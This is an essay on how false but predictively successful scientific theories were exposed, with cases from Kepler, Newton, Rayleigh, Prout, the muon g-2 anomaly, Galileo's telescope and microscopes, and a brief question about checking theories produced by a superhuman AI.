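# How predictively successful but false theories were exposed, and which of those checks would work on theories produced by AI

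## How can a false theory predict well, and how could anyone find out?

People use a scientific theory's description of the world to calculate what they should observe, and the calculations can be right even when the description is wrong. A predictively successful false theory is one whose predictions matched observation well for a long time although its central claims about the world are wrong. Ptolemaic astronomy, which put a stationary Earth at the centre of the planets' motions, forecast their positions usefully for more than a thousand years. Chemists organised a good deal of sound work around phlogiston, a substance that burning bodies supposedly give off, and engineers learned from the caloric theory, which treated heat as a fluid. *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reprints the philosopher Larry Laudan's 1981 list of successful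 but false theories, which includes the phlogiston and caloric theories.

Isaac Newton's theory of gravity shows how well a false theory can predict. By the end of the nineteenth century, according to the philosopher of science George E. Smith in *Closing the Loop*, astronomers could use it to calculate the positions of planets to within roughly 2 or 3 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), about a hundred times better than Johannes Kepler's older orbital rules allowed. Smith judges that by 1887 no scientific theory had faced more stringent tests. Thirty years later physicists were replacing it with Albert Einstein's general relativity, in which gravity is part of the geometry of space and time rather than a force that bodies exert across a distance. Newton's formulas are still a close approximation for most purposes, but physicists no longer accept that they hold exactly and everywhere,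 or that gravity is a force.

### Why a wrong theory can fit

Two theories can successfully predict the same results. In an invented example, a laboratory hangs weights from a spring and measures how far it stretches. Under Law A, the stretch in millimetres is 10 times the load in kilograms. Under Law B, it is 10 times the load plus 0.002 times the cube of the load.

| Load (kg) | Law A (mm) | Law B (mm) | Difference (mm) |
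|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10.002 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 30 | 30.054 | 0.054 |
| 5 | 50 | 50.25 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 200 | 216 | 16 |
| 50 | 500 | 750 | 250 |

Suppose the spring really follows Law B, and the laboratory has no weights above 5 kg and a ruler accurate to half a millimetre. Law A then passes every test the laboratory can run, because its residual, the difference between a measured value and the value calculated from the theory, is at most a quarter of a millimetre, which is too small for the ruler to show. A gauge accurate to a hundredth of a millimetre would reveal the residual at 5 kg. A 50 kg weight would reveal the error even with the old ruler, because Law A is wrong by a quarter of a metre at that load. Loads of a few kilograms and loads of 50 kg are different regimes, which are ranges of conditions (speed, temperature, wavelength, size, age) in which people apply a theory. Law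 B is a rival theory to Law A, meaning that it is intended to describe the same thing but predicts something different in at least one possible observation.

More precise measurements cannot rule out every rival law. Adding the product (load − 1)(load − 2)(load − 3)(load − 4)(load − 5) to Law A gives Law C. At each of the five whole-number loads one bracket is zero, so the two laws agree exactly. At 1.5 kg, however, Law C gives about 18.3 mm where Law A gives 15, and at 6 kg it gives 180 mm where Law A gives 60. Multiplying the added product by any other number gives another law that fits the same five points. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and each new measurement rules out infinitely many of them but leaves infinitely many others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes this result but cautions that scientists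 rarely if ever arrive at fundamental theories by drawing curves through points, so the mathematics by itself proves little about science. Nobody would propose Law C for a spring, for example. The philosopher John Norton goes further in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?* (2003). He dismisses the general thesis that evidence always leaves the choice of theory open as "little more than speculation" built on a poor account of how people reason from evidence.

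Less contrived cases do occur. Around 1680 Newton knew of seven ways of calculating planetary orbits, all accurate to about 5 arcminutes, a sixth of the Moon's apparent width. All seven used ellipses and differed mainly in how they located a planet along its ellipse at a given time. Kepler had the line from the Sun to the planet sweep out equal areas in equal times, while others used their own geometric constructions. Astronomers wanted a basis for choosing among them. As Smith recounts, Newton came to think that none of the seven gave the true motions, because the planets act on one another and on the Sun, and no planet traces exactly the same path twice.

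A false theory often predicts well because its wrong part hardly affects the quantity that people check. A draft book chapter, *Gettier-Like Cases are Successes of Scientific Progress* (2026), whose title refers to philosophers' puzzles about beliefs that turn out true by luck, gives an example. In 1729 James Bradley explained why the stars shift slightly in apparent position as the Earth moves. He combined the Earth's velocity with the velocity of light by ordinary Newtonian addition. For a star at right angles to the Earth's motion, this makes the angle of the shift equal to the Earth's speed divided by the speed of light, which is about 1/10,000 radians, or some 20 arcseconds. Under Einstein's special relativity, velocities don't add that way, but for this angle the two rules differ only by a term that depends on the square of that ratio, around one part in a hundred million. On a planet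 moving at half the speed of light, Bradley's method would be wrong by a little over three degrees. Bradley had no way of knowing that his method worked because the Earth moves so much more slowly than light.

Some rival theories make the same predictions for every possible observation, and philosophers call them empirically equivalent. For example, Newton's laws yield the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant velocity. Philosophers disagree about how common such equivalence is, and many want to see an actual equivalent before they doubt a theory on these grounds. Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that any verdict of equivalence is provisional, because new instruments change what people can observe. Experiments can expose a false theory like Law A, whose predictions differ from its rival's under conditions nobody has tested yet, but not one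 that is strictly equivalent to the true theory.

### When a prediction fails

Law A does not produce a number by itself. To predict 50 mm, the laboratory has to assume that the weight marked 5 kg has that mass, that the ruler's marks are evenly spaced, and that yesterday's loads did not stretch the spring for good. These are auxiliary assumptions: extra assumptions, about the instrument or the circumstances, that people need in order to get a prediction out of a theory. With T for the theory, A₁ to Aₙ for the auxiliary assumptions and O for the predicted observation, the reasoning runs:

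If T and A₁ and A₂ … and Aₙ, then O.

If O fails to appear, it follows that at least one item before the "then" is false. Nothing in the logic points to T.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem analysed a real case from optics in *Physical Theory and Experiment*. Franz Neumann had assumed that polarised light, whose vibrations keep to one direction, vibrates parallel to what physicists call its plane of polarisation. To refute him, Otto Wiener reflected a suitably polarised beam from a glass plate at 45° and let the reflected light overlap the incoming light. If Neumann was right, alternating light and dark bands should have formed parallel to the glass. They did not, and Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong.

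But Wiener also assumed that light vibrates at right angles to the ray, that the average energy of motion of the vibrations measures brightness, and that the blackening of a photographic plate tracks brightness. The mathematician Henri Poincaré showed that a physicist who measured brightness by the stored energy of the vibrating medium instead could accept Wiener's result and keep Neumann's assumption. Duhem likened the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer which part of the body is ill from symptoms affecting the whole, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart and examine each wheel.

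Nineteenth-century astronomers twice found a planet departing from the orbit they had calculated using Newton's theory. For Uranus, Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept the theory and gave up the auxiliary assumption that the Sun had only seven planets. Their calculations led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. For Mercury, astronomers tried the same remedy and proposed a planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the Sun. Vulcan does not exist, and Mercury's motion remained an anomaly, a result the accepted theory could not explain, until general relativity accounted for it. At the outset, astronomers could not tell from the form of the two problems which one called for a new planet and which for a new theory.

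Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, denies that Duhem's argument lets scientists protect any theory forever by blaming something else. The practice of astronomers supports this, because they required independent evidence for a rescue. Smith describes two centuries in which astronomers comparing calculation with observation mostly asked what further forces might be at work. They expected any proposed source to have some effect besides the residual that had suggested it, and they looked for that effect. Neptune passed because it disturbed Uranus and could also be seen through a telescope. Astronomers then added the new source to the calculation, found smaller residuals, and began again.

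A rescue should be tested by a method that does not rely on the theory being rescued. Suppose the laboratory buys the fine gauge and measures a stretch of 50.25 mm at 5 kg. A defender of Law A replies that the weight must really be 5.025 kg, which would fit the law. To check, he hangs the weight from a second spring of the same make, divides the stretch by 10, and gets 5.025 kg again. This agreement does not support his reply, because both figures depend on Law A and contain the same mistake. A mistake that makes several methods agree although all are wrong is called a shared error. A beam balance that compares the weight with a standard mass would read 5.000 kg. The balance relies on assumptions too, such as arms of equal length, but not on Law A. It is therefore an independent check, a test whose possible errors do not have the same source as the errors of the thing tested.

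### Four routes of exposure

Scientists have exposed false theories in four main ways, often using more than one in the same case. One is to measure more precisely under the same conditions. As the measurement error shrinks, a gap between prediction and observation that was too small to detect becomes visible, as it did for the spring measured with the gauge and for Mercury in astronomers' records.

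Scientists can also build a new instrument to observe something that nobody could observe before, and about which theories that agreed on everything previously observable make different predictions. The difficulty is interpreting the instrument's readings. Duhem held that no physicist can adjust an instrument or interpret a reading without some theory. Philosophers now call such observations theory-laden because their interpretation rests on a theory, often the theory of the instrument itself.

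Extrapolation means applying a theory under conditions where no one has tested it, as with the 50 kg weight. The theory's errors there can be so large that even crude instruments detect them. The work is in guessing which conditions to try and then reaching them.

Unification combines theories from separate fields that bear on the same quantity. Each theory may fit the data of its own field and still contradict the other, as when physicists and geologists calculated incompatible ages for the Earth. The contradiction exposes an error that neither field had found alone, but, as Duhem's argument suggests, it does not show which field the error is in.

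In the historical cases, human scientists ran these checks on theories that other human scientists had devised and could explain. Suppose instead that the theory came from a superhuman AI, one whose scientific work people cannot fully follow or reproduce by their own reasoning. People could test such a theory without understanding it, at least by comparing a predicted number with a measured one. They might have more trouble working out which untried regime was likely to break it, or thinking up a rival to test against it. If the same system also supplied the auxiliary assumptions and read the instruments, a match between theory and measurement could be as uninformative as the second spring was about the weight. Which of the four routes could people then still carry out themselves, and which would depend on the AI?

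## When does a small disagreement with measurement bring down a theory?

More precise measurement exposes a false theory through its residuals, the differences between calculation and observation, but a residual alone has seldom made scientists give up a theory. Astronomers relied on Newton's theory of gravity for more than two centuries, and Smith finds only one period, about three decades from 1788, when they recognised no discrepancy. They kept the theory because they usually found an explanation for the discrepancy that was consistent with it.

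### From a gap to a cause

A scientist first calculates the value that the theory and its auxiliary assumptions imply, then measures it, and subtracts one from the other. The next step is to ask whether the errors in the two numbers could have produced the difference. If the errors are independent, they combine like this:

combined error = √(measurement error² + calculation error²)

Dividing the residual by the combined error gives its size in standard deviations, the usual unit for the spread of random errors. By chance alone, about one result in twenty falls more than two standard deviations from the true value, and fewer than one in a million fall more than five away. Particle physicists conventionally require five standard deviations before they claim a discovery. In the earlier spring example, a residual of 0.25 mm with a gauge error of 0.01 mm is 25 standard deviations, assuming the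 calculation itself adds no error.

Most calculations have some uncertainty, because they use measured masses, distances and constants, and because the equations are often too hard to solve exactly. There may also be errors that nobody knows about. A badly ruled scale or a forgotten term in an equation shifts a result without widening its stated error, so a residual of many standard deviations can still come from such a mistake rather than from a flaw in the theory.

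If a residual looks real, its pattern is often the best clue to its cause. Random errors scatter, whereas a neglected influence tends to cause regular ones. Wien's law for the glow of hot bodies, for example, fell further short of the measurements at longer wavelengths. A residual can even be as large as the predicted effect. In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the predicted sign of the Earth's motion through the ether and found almost nothing.

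Smith lists thirteen possible sources of discrepancy between a planet's calculated and observed positions, and a wrong theory of gravity is only one of them. Six lie in the observations, from bad data to systematic errors whose cause nobody has identified yet. Seven lie in the calculation, including arithmetical slips, imprecise planetary masses, infinite series cut off too soon and omitted forces.

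### How Newton's theory survived its residuals

Astronomers took the law of gravity to be exact, so they attributed any systematic gap between prediction and observation to something left out of the calculation, and looked for further forces to explain it. According to Smith, the theory was in danger only if nobody could find a physical source for the gap.

The source of a discrepancy could also be planets already known, rather than a new object like Neptune. By the early 1720s astronomers knew that Jupiter and Saturn were drifting from their expected places over a much longer period than the nineteen years or so that Newton had proposed. Pierre-Simon Laplace explained the drift in 1785 by showing that the two planets speed up and slow down in a cycle of nearly 900 years. This displaces Saturn by as much as 60 arcminutes, twice the apparent width of the Moon, and Jupiter by almost half that.

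Jupiter overtakes Saturn about every twenty years. If both orbits were circles around the same centre, the pull between the planets before each meeting would cancel the pull after it. Because the orbits are slightly off-centre, the pulls don't quite cancel. Successive meetings fall about two-thirds of the way round the orbit from each other, so two out of three happen on the same side and the small remainders add up, until after some 450 years the majority moves to the other side. Laplace worked out this effect from orbit shapes that astronomers already knew.

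The Moon was a harder case. In 1919 Ernest Brown published a theory of its motion with more than 1,400 terms derived from gravity and one that he added to fit the observations. Without that term, the Moon's observed position differed from the calculated one by up to 15 arcseconds, in a wave lasting about 225 years. Brown saw two possible explanations. Either an unknown force was acting on the Moon, or the Earth was turning unevenly, which would cause timing errors because astronomers measured time by its rotation.

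In 1939, Harold Spencer Jones showed that the Moon's residuals came from the Earth's uneven rotation, which astronomers were using as a clock. A clock error, unlike an unknown force on the Moon, would give Mercury and the Sun residuals with the same rhythm as the Moon's. The size of each residual would depend on how fast the body moves across the sky, so Mercury's would be about a third of the Moon's. Spencer Jones scaled up the tiny residuals of Mercury and the Sun accordingly and found that they followed the Moon's curve. Atomic clocks later confirmed that the Earth's rotation fluctuates. Smith thinks this episode supported Newton's theory more strongly than a perfect match in 1919 would have. An astronomer can always suspect that a match comes from adjusting the theory's parameters to fit the data. But the Moon's residual curve appeared only after Brown had subtracted hundreds of gravitational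 effects, and errors in many of them would have hidden it.

Yet Newton's theory was false all along. Smith replies that the evidence showed it to be a very close approximation under the conditions of the solar system, and that what astronomers had used it to learn about the planets' effects on one another still held after Einstein's theory replaced it. That seems right, but repeated success in explaining residuals cannot distinguish an exact theory from one whose errors are still too small to notice.

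In 1895 Simon Newcomb, who had recalculated the orbits of the inner planets, listed four residuals that he could not remove. The largest, a surplus of 43 arcseconds per century in the slow turning of Mercury's orbit, was 29 times its probable error (about two-thirds of a standard deviation). It was the only one of the four that overthrew Newton's theory, after general relativity accounted for it in 1915. The other three were only two or three times their probable errors. One of them concerned the points where Venus's orbit crosses the plane of the Earth's, and Harold Jeffreys questioned general relativity in the late 1910s because it did not explain this residual. It disappeared when R. L. Duncombe reworked the motion of Venus in the early 1950s, for reasons he could not find. Unexplained deviations of Uranus also set astronomers looking for a tenth planet, until Myles Standish removed the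 deviations in 1993 by using a better value for Neptune's mass and adjusting the orbit.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos wrote that "there is no falsification before the emergence of a better theory." In *Science as Successful Prediction*, Lakatos (1970) added that people can identify the decisive anomaly only with hindsight. Newcomb's list supports the second claim. The first is harder to reconcile with the case of Johannes Kepler, who gave up a model of Mars's orbit over a small disagreement with observations, years before he had a replacement.

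### Kepler's eight arcminutes

Kepler worked from Tycho Brahe's measurements of planetary positions, which were made without a telescope and accurate to within about 2 arcminutes. In his model of Mars, which was of a traditional kind, the planet moved on a circle. The Sun was on one side of the centre, and on the other side was a point from which the planet would appear to move at a constant rate. Ptolemy had put the centre exactly midway between the two points, but Kepler did not fix its position in advance. He fitted the model to four oppositions, the moments when the Earth lies between the Sun and Mars, and by his own account repeated the calculation at least seventy times. The model then gave the direction of Mars at all twelve recorded oppositions to within about 2 arcminutes.

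At opposition, however, the Earth lies between the Sun and Mars, so Mars's direction along the zodiac is the same from both, whatever its distance. Mars's apparent height above or below the plane of the Earth's orbit does depend on distance, and so does its direction at other times. These other observations contradicted Kepler's model. He had put the centre of the circle 0.113 of its radius from the Sun, but they implied a distance of about 0.093, which is Ptolemy's midpoint. Moving the centre there made the predicted directions wrong by as much as 8 arcminutes at places about 45° from the ends of the orbit's long axis. No position of the centre fitted both sets of observations.

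Eight arcminutes is about a quarter of the Moon's width. In *Astronomia nova* (1609) Kepler explained that Ptolemy could have overlooked such an error because his observations were good only to about 10 arcminutes, but that nobody who had Brahe's observations could. Kepler gave up the circle and the point around which the planet was supposed to move at a constant rate, tried egg-shaped curves, and arrived at an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Mars's ellipse is nearly a circle, with a short axis less than half a percent shorter than the long one.

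The residual was decisive because Kepler knew how accurate Brahe's measurements were and had already made every adjustment the model allowed, so he could not blame the data or remove the error by moving the centre. His successors were less strict. Smith notes that none of the tables in use around 1680 fully matched the accuracy of Brahe's observations, yet astronomers kept the ellipse.

### Rayleigh's heavy nitrogen

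In the early 1890s, the English physicist Lord Rayleigh found that nitrogen from air was about half a percent denser than nitrogen from chemical compounds. He obtained the first kind by removing the other known gases from air, and a glass globe held 2.3102 g of it. The same globe held 2.2990 g on average of nitrogen from compounds such as nitrous oxide or urea. The difference was 11 milligrams, while three ways of preparing nitrogen from air agreed to within 0.3 milligrams.

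The difference in density between atmospheric nitrogen and nitrogen made from ammonia was at first only one part in a thousand, because Rayleigh's ammonia method also used air, which supplied most of the nitrogen. When he replaced the air with pure oxygen, the difference grew fivefold. In his 1904 Nobel lecture he advised others to magnify a small discrepancy in this way rather than try to get rid of it.

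Rayleigh then tested possible explanations. Traces of hydrogen could have made the chemical nitrogen too light, but when he added more hydrogen, his purification removed it and the density did not fall. Some of the nitrogen molecules could have broken up into single atoms, but these should have recombined in time, and the density was the same after eight months in storage. That left the possibility that the nitrogen from air contained something heavier. The chemist William Ramsay passed nitrogen from air repeatedly over hot magnesium, which absorbs nitrogen, and a gas remained that reacted with nothing and whose spectrum matched no known element. Rayleigh isolated the same gas using electric sparks instead. They announced the discovery in 1894 and named the gas argon.

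Argon accounts for the discrepancy. By modern values, it makes up about 1.18% of what is left of air after oxygen, water vapour and carbon dioxide are removed, and it is about 43% denser than nitrogen. Multiplying the two gives 0.5%, the gap that Rayleigh had measured. The discrepancy overturned no theory of gases, because the mistake was in an auxiliary assumption. Chemists had assumed for a century that the rest of the air was all nitrogen.

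### Prout's whole numbers

Rayleigh had started weighing gases partly to test a hypothesis that the English physician William Prout proposed in 1815, that the atomic weight of every element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Carbon at about 12, nitrogen at 14 and oxygen at 16 fitted well, but chlorine came out near 35.5. Prout's supporters suggested that the samples were impure, or that the true unit was half a hydrogen atom. Better purification did not bring chlorine to a whole number, and more precise weighing gave about 35.46, which is not a multiple of one half either. In 1860 the Belgian chemist Jean Stas, known for his precise measurements, called the hypothesis an illusion.

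By the procedure described above, Stas had good grounds for rejecting the hypothesis. The residual was far larger than the measurement error and remained after each improvement in technique, and every proposed way to save the hypothesis had failed. Chemists set the hypothesis aside. In 1920 Francis Aston, who had built an instrument that sorts atoms by mass, reported that chlorine consists of two isotopes, with masses very close to 35 and 37. Isotopes are forms of one element that differ in mass but behave almost identically in chemical reactions. About 76% of chlorine atoms are the lighter isotope, so the average mass is about 0.76 × 35 + 0.24 × 37 = 35.48.

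The chemists had measured correctly, but they mistakenly compared the average weight of a mixture with a rule that nearly holds for single kinds of atom. They had assumed that all atoms of an element weigh the same, and chemical purification could not show them that this was false because it does not separate isotopes. Prout was still wrong that atoms are made of hydrogen, and on a scale with oxygen at 16, Aston found hydrogen at 1.008 rather than exactly 1. Physicists later traced that small gap to the energy that binds atomic nuclei together. So chemists rejected a hypothesis that was much closer to the truth than the figure for chlorine suggested.

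### The muon's magnetism

Physicists in the 2020s nearly made the opposite mistake, blaming the accepted laws of nature for a fault in a calculation. The muon is a short-lived particle, about 207 times as heavy as the electron, that behaves like a tiny magnet. A number called g describes its magnetic strength. The simplest theory that respects relativity predicts that g is exactly 2. The Standard Model, which covers the known particles and all their forces except gravity, predicts a slightly larger value because particles that appear and vanish around the muon affect it. Physicists therefore study the excess a = (g − 2)/2, which is about 0.00116592. An undiscovered particle would also alter a, so a difference between the measured and predicted values could show that the Standard Model is incomplete.

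To measure a, physicists store muons in a magnetic ring. The muon's magnetic axis turns slightly faster than the muon circulates, and the difference between the two rates, compared with the strength of the field, gives a. An experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory measured a to 0.54 parts per million and found a value about 3.5 standard deviations from theory. Gray (2015), in *Muon g-2 Experiment at Fermilab*, expected that confirmation of this value by a more precise experiment at Fermilab would be "definitive evidence for physics beyond the Standard Model". Gohn (2016), in *The muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab*, projected a discrepancy of as much as 7.5 standard deviations.

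Fermilab did confirm it. The table gives the average of the Brookhaven and Fermilab results at each stage, with the official prediction at the time, in units of 10⁻¹¹.

| Year | Measured a | Predicted a | Residual | Combined error | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 116,592,061 ± 41 | 116,591,810 ± 43 | 251 | 59 | 4.2 |
| 2023 | 116,592,059 ± 22 | 116,591,810 ± 43 | 249 | 48 | about 5 |
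| 2025 | 116,592,071.5 ± 14.5 | 116,592,033 ± 62 | 38.5 | 64 | 0.6 |

Between 2021 and 2023 the gap between prediction and measurement stayed the same size, but it grew in standard deviations because the measurement error almost halved. Theorists then changed the prediction, and the discrepancy disappeared. The final measurement would be nearly six standard deviations from the old prediction.

About nine-tenths of the change came from one term, the effect of short-lived particles made of quarks. It contributes only about 60 parts per million of a, but the strong force that binds quarks makes it very hard to calculate. For the 2020 prediction, theorists inferred it from experiments in which electrons and their antiparticles, positrons, collide and turn into such particles, and got 6,931 ± 40. The 2025 prediction, in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (Aliberti,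 Aoyama and colleagues, 2025), instead used lattice calculations, in which supercomputers solve the equations of the strong force on a grid of points in space and time. These gave 7,132 ± 61, according to *Precision Muon Physics* (2026). This 3% increase in a minor term removed what had looked like the best evidence against the Standard Model.

The measurement also depended on calculation. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) applied corrections totalling 572 parts per billion to the data from the last three years, about four times the final uncertainty of those data. It also revised three earlier corrections, one of them to fix a sign error. These revisions moved the previous results by 50 and 98 parts per billion, while the prediction moved by about 1,900.

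The 2025 prediction agrees with the experiment, but it has a larger error than the prediction it replaced and is 4.3 times less precise than the experiment. Even with the old error of 43, though, the remaining difference of 38.5 would be less than one standard deviation, so the larger error is not what closed the gap. A later calculation, which combines lattice results with a small contribution from electron–positron data, also agrees with the experiment, and *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment* (2026) presents this as confirming the Standard Model to 0.31 parts per million. Cohen, in *Decade-long muon calculation shrinks hope for a fifth force of nature*, quotes Zoltan Fodor, who led the work, as saying that earlier calculations had all pointed toward a discrepancy as they became more precise. A small stated error does not guarantee that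 a calculation is right, and a wrong calculation can produce a false disagreement with measurement.

The conflict has now moved to the electron–positron data. *Higher-order hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g-2 from lattice QCD* (Beltran, Conigli and colleagues, 2026) calculates a smaller, related term and finds it 4.6 standard deviations from the value that most electron–positron experiments imply. The comparison leaves out CMD-3, a Russian experiment whose recent result disagrees with the earlier ones. *Review of hadronic vacuum polarization calculations via e+e− measurements* (Zhang, 2026) points out that the experiments also conflict with one another by much more than their stated errors. Repeating the work has not settled which are wrong. *New precise measurement of the e+e−→π+π−(γ) cross section with BABAR* (2026) reports that the BaBar team's preliminary new analysis,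 which uses twice the data and a different method, agrees with the team's 2009 result.

Aguillard and colleagues say that their measurement is fully compatible with the 2025 prediction, but that physicists must resolve this conflict before they can make a firm comparison. MUonE, an experiment planned at CERN, would determine the disputed term in a third way, by scattering muons off electrons.

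## How could people trust a new instrument when the theory behind it was in dispute?

Kepler could blame his model of Mars for an error of 8 arcminutes because he knew how accurate Brahe's observations were. A new instrument has no such record, and the theory used to interpret its readings may be as doubtful as the one being tested. The philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend argued that all evidence is theory-laden in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) explains that, on their view, even reading a mercury thermometer relies on a theoretical concept of temperature. If there were no other grounds for trusting a new instrument, it could never expose a false theory, because the theory's defenders could always reject the theory of the instrument instead.

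### Galileo's telescope in the sky

In January 1610 Galileo Galilei, who taught mathematics at Padua, saw small points of light beside Jupiter through a telescope that magnified about twenty times. They changed places from night to night but stayed with the planet, so he concluded that they were moons. *A Sharper Image* (2020) notes that astronomers had assumed planets have no moons. The discovery also weakened an objection to Nicolaus Copernicus's theory that the Earth moves around the Sun. His opponents said a moving Earth would leave its Moon behind, but everyone agreed that Jupiter moved, and it kept its four moons.

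Later that year Galileo saw Venus change from a small, nearly full disc to a large crescent. This was impossible in Ptolemy's astronomy. To keep Venus close to the Sun in the sky, astronomers in his tradition had it stay between the Earth and the Sun, where its sunlit side faces mostly away from us and it can never look nearly full. Their theory predicted the direction of Venus well but put the planet in the wrong place. The phases did not prove Copernicus right, because the system Brahe had proposed, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth, predicts the same phases.

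Nobody could check Galileo's telescopic observations with the naked eye. Museo Galileo's *Martin Horky* reports that in April 1610 Galileo demonstrated his telescope in Bologna to the astronomer Antonio Magini and his assistant Martin Horky, who both maintained that Jupiter's moons were an optical illusion. Horky wrote to Kepler that the telescope worked wonders on earthly objects but deceived people in the sky. Wootton's *Galileo's telescopes* recounts that Cesare Cremonini, a philosopher at Padua and a friend of Galileo's, refused to look at all. In a letter to Kepler, reproduced in Famous Trials' *August 19, 1610*, Galileo complained that many people in five cities had seen the moons and were still undecided.

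Galileo promised a book on how the telescope worked but never published it, so his critics had no theory of the instrument to examine. Historians have usually held that he improved it by trial and error, but Zik and Hon (2013) disagree in *Galileo's Knowledge of Optics and the Functioning of the Telescope*. Galileo's kind of telescope has a convex lens at the front and a concave lens at the eye. The focal length of the front lens divided by that of the eye lens gives the magnification, and the difference between them gives the length of the tube. In August 1609 he showed the Venetians a telescope that magnified nine times and was about 60 cm long. Focal lengths of 663 mm and 73 mm fit this, since 663/73 is about 9 and 663 − 73 is 590. A craftsman who used an ordinary 200 mm spectacle lens as the eyepiece would have needed a front lens of 1,800 mm and a tube 1.6 m long. Zik and Hon infer that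 Galileo understood the optics. They find it hard to believe that he simply tried stronger and stronger eyepieces, but he may have.

Feyerabend used Galileo's case to attack the idea that science advances by following rational rules. He claimed that the telescope was unreliable because it did not magnify consistently, and that Galileo had used one weak idea, the telescope's reliability, to support another, the motion of the planets around the Sun. On this reading, Galileo's opponents had the better arguments.

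*Is Magnification Consistent?* (2009) argues that Feyerabend misunderstood magnification. Galileo at first thought the telescope enlarged stars less than planets, but his observations as a whole fit ordinary physics. He put the width of a sixth-magnitude star, about the faintest visible to the naked eye, at 5/6 of an arcsecond. This answers the charge of inconsistency but not the worry behind it, because Galileo's telescope showed false star discs as consistently as it showed real moons. The discs seen in small telescopes come from diffraction, the spreading of light waves as they pass through an opening, and the stars' true apparent widths are hundreds of times smaller.

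The moons behave differently from the discs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that a faulty lens might produce spots of light, but it would hardly produce spots that go into eclipse and move like a small planetary system. The moons also obey Kepler's third law, by which the cube of a body's distance from the centre, divided by the square of its period, is the same for every body in the system. With distances in Jupiter's radii and periods in days, the innermost of Galileo's moons gives 5.9³/1.77² and the outermost 26.4³/16.7², and both come to about 66. Nobody could have used this argument in 1610, because Kepler published the law in 1619. But anyone could already follow the spots from night to night, and their regular motion did not depend on a theory of lenses or on Copernicus.

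Other people also saw Jupiter's moons fairly quickly. Biagioli points out in *Replication or Monopoly?* that astronomers commonly accepted Galileo's claims within nine months of publication, although Jupiter was out of sight for two of them. Feyerabend's account makes this hard to explain. Galileo kept the details of his lenses to himself and sent telescopes to princes and cardinals rather than to astronomers who might compete with him. Antonio Santini, a Venetian merchant, nevertheless built his own and saw the moons by May. Kepler saw them at the end of the summer, through a telescope that Galileo had meant for someone else, and the Jesuit mathematicians in Rome confirmed them in December. Santini's success made it unlikely that a flaw in Galileo's own lenses produced the moons, but a flaw common to all such telescopes could still have produced them.

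### Testing on known objects

The most obvious way to test an instrument is to use it on something familiar. Venetian officials who looked through Galileo's telescope from the tower of St Mark's could make out distant towns on the lagoon that they already knew. Scientists call this calibration. Before using a new spectrometer, which separates light into its wavelengths, they can check that it reproduces hydrogen's known pattern of lines. They can also look for a distortion they know must occur. For example, chemists who had to mix a sample with oil expected the oil's spectrum to appear on top of the sample's, and trusted the instrument more when it did.

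Calibration on familiar objects is valid only if the instrument works the same way on unfamiliar ones. Horky accepted what the telescope showed on Earth but doubted that its success with towers made it reliable for planets. Many of his contemporaries believed that the heavens were made of a different substance from anything on Earth. Hacking observes in *Microscopes* that Galileo had to assume the laws of vision are the same in both places.

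### Different microscopes, the same dots

Microscopists had no reliable theory of their instrument either. Early lenses blurred the image and gave it coloured fringes, and in 1800 the anatomist Xavier Bichat, a founder of the study of tissues, banned microscopes from his laboratory. Hacking thinks he was right. Certain globules seen under the microscope were artefacts, effects that the instrument itself produces, but researchers were still arguing in the 1860s over whether they belonged to living tissue.

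In 1873 the physicist Ernst Abbe showed that a microscope builds its image by recombining light that the specimen has diffracted. Until then people had thought it worked like a stronger magnifying glass. Yet biologists went on believing most of what they had already seen through microscopes, and Hacking takes this as evidence that their confidence had never come from the theory. In his view people need theory to build a microscope, but they learn to use one by practice, for example by injecting fluid into a chosen part of a cell and watching what happens.

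Hacking's main example concerns dense bodies, small dots that appear in blood platelets under an electron microscope. They could have been artefacts, and Hacking's teacher Richard Skaer expected to prove that they were. Skaer fixed slices of platelets to a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square, so that he could find the same spot again, and photographed them with an electron microscope. He then took the slices with the most striking patterns of dots, stained them with a fluorescent dye and photographed them with a light microscope. The dots appeared in the same arrangement in the same squares, and within five minutes Skaer had changed his mind. The electron microscope records electrons that pass through the specimen, while the light microscope records light that the dye gives off. Hacking argues that it would be "a preposterous coincidence" if two such different processes produced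 identical false patterns.

Hacking also explains why we should believe that the grid is what it seems to be. The manufacturers draw a large lettered grid in ink, shrink it photographically and deposit metal on the result. Under almost any microscope, the letters look the same as in the drawing. To doubt the tiny grid, a sceptic would have to suppose that the shrinking went wrong and that a dozen unrelated kinds of microscope all give the same false image.

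The grid calibrates a microscope on an object of known shape, but its letters are much larger than dense bodies, so it has a limit similar to that of the Venetian towers. The only evidence for the dots themselves is that different instruments agree, which is good evidence as long as the instruments share no source of error. Judging that they share none takes some theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes, because we rely on our theory of light to count two microscopes as different. But little theory is needed, and it has nothing to do with blood cells.

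### Thermometers checked against themselves

For thermometers, the circle can be stated mathematically. A thermometer shows the volume of a liquid, Y, and people want the temperature, X, so they need the function f in X = f(Y). To find f by experiment, they would already have to know X. The philosopher Hasok Chang centres a chapter of his book *Inventing Temperature* (2004) on this problem, and NYU's lecture notes, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, go through the chapter and its data.

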